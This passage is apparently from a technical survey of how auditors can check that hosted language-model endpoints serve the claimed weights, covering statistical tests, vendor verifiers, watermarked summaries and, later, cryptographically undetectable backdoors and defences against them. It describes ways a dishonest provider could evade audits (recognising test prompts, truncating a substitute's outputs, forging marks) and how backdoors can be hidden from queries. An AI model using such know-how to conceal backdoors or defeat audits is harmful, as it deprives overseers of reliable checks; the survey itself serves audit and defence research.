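Cai and colleagues examined how well such methods work against a provider that wants to avoid detection, and their results were mostly discouraging. They trained four kinds of text classifier to separate originals from 8-bit copies, using 10,000 replies from each version of four models. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. The same setup had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy in earlier work, so the failure was not due to the classifiers. The MMD can detect a difference too small to see in any single reply, as it did for the quantized 70B models, because it compares whole batches, while a classifier labels one text at a time.

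Benchmark scores were not much help either. On the MMLU exam, Llama 3 70B and its 8-bit copy scored 0.33 percentage points apart, about twice the spread between repeated runs. An auditor who repeated the exam enough times might detect that gap, but a provider that does not disclose its temperature could attribute the gap to that setting.

The most serious objection concerns partial substitution. It was the MMD test that did no better than chance in their simulation with a fifth of the replies from an 8-bit copy, and its formula explains why. Let $R$ be the substitute's distribution and $r$ the fraction of requests it answers, so that $Q = (1-r)P + rR$. Putting this into the formula gives

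$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = r^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,R)$$

When $r$ is 20%, the signal is only 4% of what it would be under full substitution. The noise in the estimate shrinks in proportion to the number of replies, so the auditor needs about 25 times as many, or roughly 6,250 a side instead of 250. At 2024 prices, that would still have cost less than $25 per audit. Catching a substitute on 1% of requests would take 10,000 times as many replies as catching full substitution, which is impractical.

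Switching off randomness and comparing replies exactly cannot replace a statistical test. When Cai and colleagues tried this, the replies never matched. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

A provider could also recognise the original MMD test's queries fairly easily and answer only those honestly, because few ordinary customers send the same 25 prompts ten times each.

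### Asking each question once

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids such repetition. The auditor sends each prompt to the endpoint once and to her reference copy many times. She scores every reply by how unexpected its tokens are given the reference copy's predictions, then ranks the endpoint's reply among the reference copy's replies. If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it should be in the lowest tenth for about one prompt in ten. If the endpoint's replies bunch in one part of the ranking, the model is probably different.

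The prompts can be ordinary user questions, which are harder for a provider to recognise. The test also detected partial substitution better than the MMD did when the researchers mixed replies from Gemma 2 9B with replies from a 4-bit copy. However, it requires more computing. According to *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the auditor needs 100 requests to the endpoint and 10,000 replies from the reference copy.

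Both tests often flag an unchanged model when it has a hidden system prompt. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, added system prompts to five models without changing the weights. The MMD test flagged these models 67% of the time and the rank test 53%. The test introduced in *AgentProv* flagged them only 7% of the time. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs with different names, and records which one the model picks. These preferences come from training, and a system prompt seldom changes them. The test still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in the main experiment, though none of those models had more than 14 billion parameters.

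Wang and colleagues count the 67% as false positives, which is correct if the auditor wants to know only which weights are running. If she is checking the whole deployed system, the MMD test should flag a hidden prompt.

Ordinary settings can also make even a developer's own endpoint differ from a plain reference copy of the same model. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that one such endpoint applies a strong penalty against repeating words.

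### A developer checks its vendors

Developers of open-weight models have their own reason to check other companies' endpoints, since users may blame the model for a vendor's mistakes. The Chinese company Moonshot AI designed its open-weight model Kimi K2 to work with tools such as search engines and code interpreters. After complaints about how it performed at other companies, the developer released Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to each vendor. For each request, it records whether the vendor's model calls a tool and whether Moonshot's own service does. It combines the results in an F1 score:

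$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of requests on which both the vendor and Moonshot call a tool, $FP$ the number on which only the vendor does, and $FN$ the number on which only Moonshot does. A second measure is the share of the vendor's tool calls that have a valid format.

Moonshot ran its own service repeatedly to measure how closely its outputs agreed from run to run. For K2 Thinking the average agreement was 76%, so Moonshot accepts any vendor above 73%. For an earlier version, K2 0905, the average was 84% and the threshold is 80%. This is a null test like Kaplan's, but Moonshot chose the margins by judgement and does not give a false-alarm rate.

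In the November 2025 results, two vendors fell below the threshold for each version. For K2 Thinking, Chutes called tools 3,657 times, compared with 1,958 for Moonshot. For K2 0905, Nebius called them 644 times, compared with Moonshot's 1,274. Different vendors did poorly on the format measure. Groq failed the first measure for K2 0905 although all its tool calls were valid, while Together passed the first measure with only 72% of its calls valid.

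Moonshot competes with these vendors, so it benefits if they look bad. But it has published half of the requests, and anyone can rerun them. EvalScope's *k2 verifier* packages the same check for use with other evaluation software. Vendors can also learn to recognise the published requests.

### Genuine weights that failed

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly the right model can do on such a check. A contributor to vLLM, the open-source program for serving models, downloaded the genuine K2 0905 weights and ran Moonshot's test on them. He got 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's service had made 1,286.

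He found three causes, all in the software around the model, so fixing them would not change a hash of the weights. First, vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering. Second, when an earlier message was empty, the software pasted a fragment of its own internal data into the conversation. Third, vLLM discarded usable tool calls if their labels differed slightly from the expected format. After he and Moonshot fixed the prompt formatting, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 and the F1 score to 83.6%, above the threshold.

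About a quarter of the model's tool calls still failed, many because they used a tool that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to an unavailable tool. Because the test uses this deployed service as its standard, a vendor that runs the published weights perfectly can still fail to meet it.

This probably explains why four vendors had similar scores in the K2 0905 results. Between 71% and 73% of each vendor's calls were valid, close to the 73% and 76% that Moonshot measured for two open-source serving programs without any vendor involved. The vendors may have been running such software without the extra component. Four separate substitutions would be unlikely to produce such similar scores.

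Moonshot later replaced the check with a broader set of tests. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that wrong sampling settings caused many of the poor scores users had noticed. The new procedure therefore begins by checking that an endpoint enforces the right settings. It then tests images, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming, and takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each. That is too slow to repeat every day, so an endpoint has time to change between runs.

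### Six DeepSeek endpoints, six flags

A more recent audit flagged every third-party endpoint it tested. In August 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues, a team at the Chinese company Tencent, compared six endpoints for a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own service. They sent 12 fixed prompts 50 times each and asked for only one token in reply. They then compared how often each token came back with the probabilities that DeepSeek's service reports. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

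$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{P_i}$$

DeepSeek's service had a divergence of −0.0007 from itself after a correction for sampling noise, so it passed. The six others had divergences between 0.12 and 0.57, and all failed with adjusted p-values below 0.1%. For comparison, if the official model answered "yes" and "no" equally often to a prompt, an endpoint that answered "yes" 75% of the time would have a divergence of 0.13, and one that answered "yes" about 97% of the time would have a divergence of 0.57.

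These differences are large, but it is unlikely that all six companies were secretly serving another model. The endpoint with the lowest score declared its 8-bit precision in its name. All six were compared with a single official service, so something unusual about that service could also have raised every score. Comparing the six with one another would help to separate these explanations. Gao and colleagues did this kind of comparison for Llama 3.1 405B, which was too large for them to run. They measured the distances between four providers and found them closer together than for the earlier Llama models.

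Occasional bad replies may not show up in an average, so the Tencent team had each endpoint write 20 long passages and measured how improbable the tokens were according to DeepSeek's service. DigitalOcean's endpoint had one of the lowest average scores on the first test but the most extreme passages on the second. It also passed 82.6% of the shortest quarter of a set of computer tasks but only 13.6% of the longest quarter. Long tasks give more chances for something to go wrong, but they are also harder, and the gap between DigitalOcean and the other endpoints did not widen steadily as the tasks grew longer. The team says the extreme passages and the failures on long tasks may be connected, but that this needs more testing.

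### Finding the cause of a flag

An auditor with a reference copy can narrow down the cause of a flag by trying to reproduce the endpoint's behaviour. She can run her copy at 8 bits, at a lower temperature or with a likely system prompt, and check whether any of these changes brings the distance close to zero. If one does, she has a plausible explanation to raise with the provider, although a different change might produce the same replies. If none does, she has more reason to suspect a different model.

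Whether the cause is a breach depends on what the provider disclosed. *Token Arena* (2026), a public ranking of endpoints, scores each endpoint from 0 to 100 by how closely its token probabilities match those of the developer's service, but does not penalise a provider that mentions quantization in the product's name. This rule is sensible and gives providers a reason to be open. The lowest category is less sensible, because it labels any endpoint that scores below 95 "quantized or modified", and the genuine Kimi weights could easily have scored that low on faulty software.

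## API-TAIL: finding a substitute in one reply out of ten

Genuine Kimi weights failed Moonshot's check because of the software around them. Smaller software differences are common among companies that serve the same model, since the weights file does not specify many of the settings. *API-TAIL*, which TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, describes a test that tolerates such differences and can still detect when another model writes one reply in ten.

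### Settings on which honest providers differ

A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the serving software uses the scores to pick the next token. The temperature sets how random the pick is. *Truncation* removes unlikely tokens before the pick. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. A *presence penalty* reduces repetition by lowering the score of every token that has already appeared in the reply. Some providers also add their own system prompt.

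Users who leave these settings blank get defaults. Modular's serving software fills in each blank setting from the model's configuration file, or uses its own default if the file doesn't give one. Some providers choose their own defaults. Alibaba Cloud's *OpenAI Chat*, the manual for the platform that serves Alibaba's Qwen models, lists default presence penalties from 0 to 1.5, depending on the model and on whether it reasons before answering. Doubleword, an independent provider, follows the Qwen team's advice for one model (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20) and sets the presence penalty to 1.5.

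Serving software can change a model's results even when the user controls every setting available to her. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five serving programs with a reference program, using the same weights, requested settings and hardware. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference program and 61.9% on Ollama, one of the five. By default, Ollama penalised repeated tokens, which disrupts step-by-step working. It also inserted a start-of-text marker, although the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged. Switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, and removing the marker raised it by 7.4.

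The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. An auditor who measures refusals can therefore get noticeably different results from two programs running identical weights.

### Does the endpoint fit the type?

An auditor who compares an endpoint with one reference set-up will flag some honest providers for their settings. TokenRhythm instead defines a set $C$ of acceptable configurations of the claimed model $M$. The null hypothesis is that the provider uses one of them:

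$$H_0: \text{ for some } c \in C,\quad P_{actual}(y|x) = P_{M,c}(y|x) \text{ for all prompts } x$$

Statisticians call this a *composite* null hypothesis because it covers many distributions instead of one. Comparing an endpoint with a single reference is like checking whether two values in a program are equal. Testing a composite null is like checking a value's type, so 3 and 5 would both pass as integers even though they are not equal.

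The auditor has to define this type herself, using her judgement about which configurations to include. TokenRhythm's set has 16 to 19 configurations per experiment, including copies with 8-bit or 4-bit weights, so the test treats compressed copies as acceptable. If the provider has promised full precision, the auditor should leave compressed copies out.

Zhu and colleagues take a stricter view. They count it as an advantage that their rank-based uniformity test detects a changed temperature or top-p, because a provider that lets users choose these settings ought to apply them. That is reasonable when the auditor states the settings in her requests, but if she leaves them blank, the provider breaks no promise by using an unusual default.

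Their test has a single reference. It ranks the endpoint's reply to each prompt among $m$ replies from the reference copy, by how unexpected the tokens are. If the endpoint's reply to prompt $i$ scores $s_i$ and the reference replies score $s_{ij}$, the endpoint's rank is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\left(\#\{j: s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i \cdot \#\{j: s_{ij} = s_i\}\right)$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far $n$ ranks, sorted from smallest to largest, depart from the even spread that an unchanged model would give:

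$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Four evenly spaced ranks (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give 0.02. Four ranks bunched at the top (0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95) give 0.61.

On live endpoints, this test flagged Llama 3.2 3B at two companies, Nebius (96% of trials) and Novita (99%). It flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in only 19% of trials. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test flagged that endpoint every time because the endpoint left out the space at the start of each reply. Once the researchers put the space back, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%.

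### Scoring a batch of replies

TokenRhythm's test starts from the idea that a provider's settings shift all of its replies together, while a substitute model adds a few replies that stand out from the rest. The auditor sends each prompt once and feeds every reply through her reference copy, which gives a probability $q_{t,T}$ for each token at position $t$ and temperature $T$. The *surprisal* of the token that actually appeared is $s_t(T) = -\ln q_{t,T}(y_t)$, which is high for unlikely tokens. Let $H_t(T)$ be the surprisal to expect at that position and $\sigma_t^2(T)$ its variance. The score of a reply of $L$ tokens is its excess surprisal in units of standard deviation:

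$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L}\sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

If the claimed model wrote the reply at temperature $T$, this score roughly follows the standard normal distribution. It averages zero and exceeds 3 about once in 740 replies.

The auditor doesn't know the provider's temperature, so she tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01. She keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero:

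$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_T \left|\sum_{r=1}^{N} z_r(T)\right|$$

She then counts the replies that still score above 3, and calls this number $K$. To set the threshold, she generates replies on her own copy under every acceptable configuration, simulates many honest audits of each, and finds the count that 95% of them do not exceed. The threshold $\tau$ is the largest of these:

$$\tau = \max_{c \in C}\; q_{0.95}(K \mid c)$$

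She flags the endpoint if $K > \tau$. Adding a configuration to $C$ can raise this threshold but never lower it, so each extra allowance for honest providers may make substitution harder to detect.

A toy model with only two possible tokens at each position, one common and one rare, shows the effect of the alignment. Suppose the rare token has a probability $q$ of 10% at temperature 0.5 and 25% at temperature 1. For a reply with $j$ rare tokens, the score simplifies to

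$$z = \frac{j - Lq}{\sqrt{Lq(1-q)}}$$

The auditor collects ten replies of 48 tokens, which contain 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13, 15 and 24 rare tokens.

| Temperature | Expected rare tokens | Standard deviation | Average score | Replies above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If she assumed a temperature of 0.5, four replies would look suspicious. The alignment gives a temperature of 1, at which only the reply with 24 rare tokens stands out, with a score of 4. If batches of ten replies from the audited model almost never contain such a reply, the threshold is zero and she flags the endpoint.

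The odd reply also shifts the temperature chosen in the alignment, which lowers its own score. The other nine replies alone would fit a temperature of about 0.88, at which the odd reply would have scored 4.6. This effect grows as the substitute writes more of the replies. If all ten had 24 rare tokens, the top temperature of 1.80 would bring every score down to 2.1, and the batch would pass. TokenRhythm tested substitution of 5%, 10% and 25% of requests, so an auditor who suspects complete substitution should also run another kind of test.

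### Results on 26 endpoints

TokenRhythm tested two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, at 26 endpoints with no known peculiarities. It sent one kind of request with the temperature fixed at 0.5 and replies cut off at 30 tokens, and another that imitated ordinary use, with the provider's default sampling and up to 400 tokens. The company also collected replies from six substitute models and mixed them into genuine ones. The main collection has 143,955 replies. An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16, not counting the two to eight minutes it needs on a graphics chip.

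The highest false-alarm rate at any of the 26 endpoints was 6.9%. This table gives the power when a substitute wrote 10% of 200 replies:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | User-style replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an independent provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
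| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

API-TAIL had at least 69% power in 13 of the 16 cases. The rank test and the MMD test had zero power against the main substitute for each model when TokenRhythm calibrated them for the same acceptable configurations. This comparison covered only short replies, and TokenRhythm had adapted both tests. The MMD test used two replies per prompt instead of its usual ten, but a separate run on Qwen with ten also detected nothing, even at 25% substitution. The breadth of the null hypothesis, which includes every acceptable configuration, probably explains much of the two tests' failure. Both measure the batch as a whole, so their thresholds must allow for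 the shift that a change of settings alone produces, and 20 substituted replies among 200 may shift the batch less than that.

The figures have two weaknesses. TokenRhythm classed endpoints as honest based on what they advertised and a short check that they applied the temperature setting, but it did not verify their weights. It also took the genuine replies in each mixture from its own copy of the model at standard settings, so the test could have less power against a provider that uses unusual settings.

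The test also depends on whether the auditor has anticipated how a provider configures the model. TokenRhythm had included penalty settings in $C$ because it had profiled the Qwen developer's own endpoint earlier. When it removed them, the false-alarm rate for that endpoint rose to 26.9% on short replies. Another provider documents that it adds its own system prompt. Although $C$ contained a default system prompt, the test flagged that provider's Qwen endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with user-style ones.

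### The older release that passed

For an auditor who wants to know whether users still get the version she examined, the most relevant substitute is another release of the same model, which is also the one this test detects least reliably. When Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, came from an independent provider, the test detected it in 69% of user-style audits at 10% substitution and 98% at 25%. When it came from the developer's own platform, the rates were 0% and 7%, and doubling the number of requests to 400 did not change them.

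At 25% substitution, 50 of the 200 replies come from the older release. The threshold in this experiment was five high-scoring replies. If the counts vary as ordinary random counts do, an audit that exceeds this threshold only 7% of the time has about three high-scoring replies on average. So about 47 of the 50 would look like replies from the newer model.

TokenRhythm gives no reason and writes only that this deployment "remains difficult to detect", but its other results suggest that the platform's default settings are the most likely cause. On short replies with a fixed temperature, the test caught the platform's version slightly more often than the independent provider's, so the platform was not simply serving the newer model under the old name. Length alone is also an unlikely cause, because the independent provider's long replies were easier to catch than its short ones.

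Truncation could have this effect. The test looks for tokens that the claimed model considers very unlikely, and when TokenRhythm scored only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, power against the independent provider's version fell from 69% to 8%. A platform that truncates the older model's choices would remove many of the unlikely tokens the test relies on before the auditor sees them. Alibaba Cloud lists 20 as the default top-k for most of its models, but the list dates from March 2026 and does not name this release. A presence penalty would have the opposite effect, because it pushes the model towards less likely tokens. An auditor could settle this by running the older release herself with the platform's defaults and switching them off one at a time.

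If truncation is the cause, a dishonest provider could easily evade the test by giving its substitute cautious settings. The simulated providers did not try this. They substituted at random and used the replies unchanged.

### Closed models: recording a baseline

The rank test and TokenRhythm's test both need a reference copy, which an outside auditor of a closed model does not have. She can compare a relay with the developer's own service, but that does not help if the developer changed the model. She can instead record the endpoint's behaviour during the audit and look for changes later.

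Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to do this with prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the first token of the reply. They call these *border inputs*. If the two tokens' scores differ by $\delta$, their probabilities at temperature $T$ have the ratio

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{\delta/T}$$

When two tokens tie exactly, each appears half the time at any temperature. If a change in the weights opens a gap of 0.001 between their scores, the ratio of their probabilities at temperature 1 becomes 1.001 to 1, which nobody would notice. At temperature 0.0001 it becomes about 22,000 to 1, so one of the tokens almost never appears. Exact ties ought to be rare, but computers round the scores, which makes ties more common. Small run-to-run variations in their arithmetic can also change which token appears.

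To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. She then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to set a baseline. Each later check needs only three replies per prompt.

In controlled tests on nine small models, a changed copy scored as more different than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, at a cost equivalent to $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The MMD test had a rate of 61% at the same cost. The researchers also found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI confirms one of these in its changelog. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

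This method has no set of acceptable configurations, so new hardware or a software update can trigger it as well as new weights. A flag therefore gives the auditor a reason to question the provider but does not prove a substitution. The baseline also reflects only the model being served when she recorded it. If she evaluated a pre-release version through a private endpoint, a baseline from the public service cannot show whether the public model matches the one she evaluated. The method also requires access to the first token. It failed on two Amazon endpoints because the service hid the model's reasoning, as many closed services do.

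### Closed models: a hidden mark in the summary

Services that hide a model's reasoning often show the user a summary of it. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that the auditor put a secret mark in this summary. Their system, SUMMARK, requires the provider's cooperation. The auditor gets access to each model once, before deployment. She uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary as that model's marked tokens, then trains an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, which makes the model use those tokens more often in its summaries.

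After deployment she needs only the summary and the name of the claimed model $m$. She counts the marked tokens, $C_m$, and compares the count with the mean $\mu_m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_m$ for genuine summaries of the same length:

$$Z_m = \frac{C_m - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

If the score is below a preset threshold, the summary probably came from another model. The mark is a kind of declared name, but the auditor issues it and the provider should be unable to copy it.

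The main experiments used four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With the false-alarm rate at 1%, SUMMARK detected on average 99.9% of substituted summaries for mathematics problems, 97.5% for general questions and 100% for programming. The detection rate for the hardest pair of models was 87.4%. Classifiers based on differences in unmarked summaries averaged between 25% and 87%. SUMMARK hardly changed the models' accuracy on the tasks. It tests each summary separately, so mixing in genuine replies does not dilute the evidence as it does in a batch test.

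The mark covers only the summary, however. A provider could use a cheap model to write the answer and the genuine model to write the summary, and SUMMARK would not detect this, as the researchers acknowledge. Rewriting the summaries also weakens the mark, and a bilingual rewrite cut average detection to 79%. When the researchers trained a substitute to imitate marked summaries, the test accepted up to 63% of its forgeries, depending on the pair of models.

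SUMMARK also assumes that the provider can run the adapter without being able to copy it. The researchers suggest that the auditor could host the adapter herself or place it in a protected program on the provider's servers, but they do not build either. An auditor who has such a program might do better to use it to hash the weights.

SUMMARK defines a model by its family and number of parameters, which is the most serious gap for an auditor who returns in June. An adapter fits any weights of the right shape, so a provider could attach the adapter to a retrained version of the same model. That version might well produce the mark, and the main experiments do not test this case.

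## Models that no query can tell apart, and identical behaviour from different weights

A behavioural check can detect a difference only if it appears in the replies the auditor collects. Suppose the served model answers differently from the audited one on one input in a million. If she sends 10,000 random queries, the chance that none of them reveals the difference is

$$(1-0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99$$

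She would need about three million queries for a 95% chance of seeing the difference once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion requests a day, users would encounter the difference about 1,000 times daily.

Jones and colleagues have a partial remedy. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in a while if someone keeps asking. They estimate each query's probability of producing the bad reply, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to a larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But this works only if some of the tested queries come close to causing the rare failure.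 If someone has planted a behaviour that only a secret input sets off, testing other queries may give no hint of it.

### A backdoor that queries cannot find

A planted behaviour of this kind is called a *backdoor*. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are infeasible to find with any practical number of queries. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount.

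The theorem assumes that *one-way functions* exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Almost all modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde{h}$ its backdoored version. Let $A$ be any efficient algorithm that sends queries to one of them, chooses each query in the light of earlier answers, and outputs 1 if it concludes that the model has a backdoor. Then

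$$\left|\Pr[A^{h} = 1] - \Pr[A^{\tilde{h}} = 1]\right| \le n^{-\omega(1)}$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, which the trainer can raise by using a longer key. The right-hand side shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for any fixed $c$. The first probability is the false-alarm rate and the second is the power, so by the theorem, no efficient test has noticeably more power than its false-alarm rate. A reference copy doesn't help, because even an auditor who can query both models cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ.

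The idea comes from digital signatures. The backdoored model behaves normally unless an input carries a valid signature. Only the keyholder can produce one, so an auditor who found a triggering input would have forged a signature. More queries would eventually reveal a difference that affected one input in a million, but they don't help here, however cleverly the auditor chooses them.

The proof applies to models that output a class or a number. It shows that such backdoors are possible but is not evidence that any provider has used one.

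### What reading the weights adds

Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who can read the weights may be able to work out that this model has a backdoor, although she still could not find an input that triggers it. They therefore give other constructions for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. In these, the trainer runs the normal training method on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers that method uses. Under stronger assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, no efficient observer can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data.

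Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of these constructions somebody without the key can fool the model more effectively than the keyholder can. Their own backdoor avoids this problem and works in deeper networks. It lets the trainer change an input a great deal while barely changing the output. But it requires the network's first layer to be a fixed random matrix, whereas the first layer of a large language model is trained. They also describe earlier work that extended hidden backdoors to some language models but required far too much computation to be practical.

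| Result | What the observer sees | Models covered | Who cannot detect the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first construction | Replies only | Any classifier | Any efficient observer |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, later constructions | All weights and training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Any efficient observer |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All weights | Some deep networks | Any observer, apart from a small error |

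In all three cases the observer has to judge a model without a record of what its weights should be. An auditor who recorded a hash of the weights in March has an easier task, because a backdoor planted after the audit changes the hash. But if the backdoor was already there in March, the hash will still match in June, correctly confirming that the weights have not changed.

### Limits on backdoors, and defences

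Not every attacker can hide a backdoor this well. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could recover the rule whenever the attack worked. However, the defender needs examples of triggers to start from, and the result doesn't cover a dishonest provider who edits the weights directly.

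Another defence is to check inputs for the trigger while the model is in use. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the defender sees the whole model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The attacker must be able to plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger. An efficient defence exists if the model belongs to a class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for programs in general. Neural networks can imitate such programs, so the guarantee does not cover all networks.

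It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Their example is a program that does arithmetic modulo $n$ but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find 3 + 4 modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit, the user picks a random number, say 8. She asks for 3 + 8 (which gives 1), 4 − 8 (which gives 6) and then 1 + 6, which gives 7. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time, and she can repeat this with other random numbers and take the majority answer. This can work even if someone has corrupted the program's answer to 3 + 4, because she doesn't ask for that sum directly.

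The method depends on a known relation between the answers to different questions. The researchers prove that it works when the correct answers nearly follow certain simple patterns, such as a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody has a comparable formula for good chatbot replies.

### The same function in a different file

The opposite problem is that two files can differ while the models behave identically. Take a network that turns a number $x$ into an output using two hidden units:

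$$f(x) = a_1\max(0,\, w_1x+b_1) + a_2\max(0,\, w_2x+b_2)$$

Each unit multiplies $x$ by a weight $w$, adds $b$, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies by an output weight $a$. Suppose the first unit has $w=1$, $b=0$ and $a=2$, and the second has $w=-1$, $b=3$ and $a=5$. The file lists these numbers in order.

| Version | Numbers in the file | Output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0, 2, −1, 3, 5 | 2 + 10 = 12 |
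| Units swapped | −1, 3, 5, 1, 0, 2 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| First unit rescaled | 2, 0, 1, −1, 3, 5 | 2 + 10 = 12 |

Swapping the units only changes the order of the two terms in the sum, so the output is the same for every $x$. In the last row, the first unit's incoming weight is doubled and its output weight is halved, and the two changes cancel out. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general equations for both swapping and rescaling. All three files have different hashes, so an auditor who compares hashes will get a false alarm.

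A layer of $n$ units has $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$ possible orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten units and about $8 \times 10^{81}$ for sixty. Layers in large language models have thousands of units, and the total for a model is the product of the numbers for its layers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) lists six ways of reordering or rotating a language model's weights that leave its outputs unchanged. On a real computer, the outputs may differ very slightly because adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

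A developer can have honest reasons to reorder weights. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes how a developer can give each recipient a differently arranged copy, so that a leaked file can be traced to whoever leaked it. The hash of each copy would then differ from the auditor's, as it can after a change of file format. If the developer gives the auditor the list of swaps, the auditor can reverse them and hash the result. Reversing a rotation is harder, because rounding may leave some of the last digits different.

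Some fingerprints ignore such rearrangements. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) multiplies pairs of weight matrices so that the changes cancel, then records numerical properties of the products that reordering cannot alter. The fingerprint is also designed to survive fine-tuning and quantization, because its purpose is to show that one model derives from another. This makes it unsuitable for checking whether anyone has retrained the model since the audit.

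Even with both files, she may have no fast way to test whether the two networks compute the same function. For networks built from units like those above, *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that this is feasible with one hidden layer but coNP-complete with two or more. So, under the standard assumptions of complexity theory, no method is fast for every pair of these deeper networks.

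### Which sameness an audit needs

The answer depends on the evidence behind the auditor's conclusions. Suppose she sent 1,000 random dangerous requests in March and got 1,000 refusals. By the $3/r$ rule, she can say with 95% confidence that the model complies with fewer than about 0.3% of such requests. If she repeats the test in June with the same result, she can make the same claim about the served model, whatever its weights are. Behavioural equivalence is enough for this claim, as long as the system doesn't recognise the test and respond differently.

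*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for *black-box* audits, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. They work on any kind of model, carry less risk than audits with deeper access, and measure how the system behaves. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

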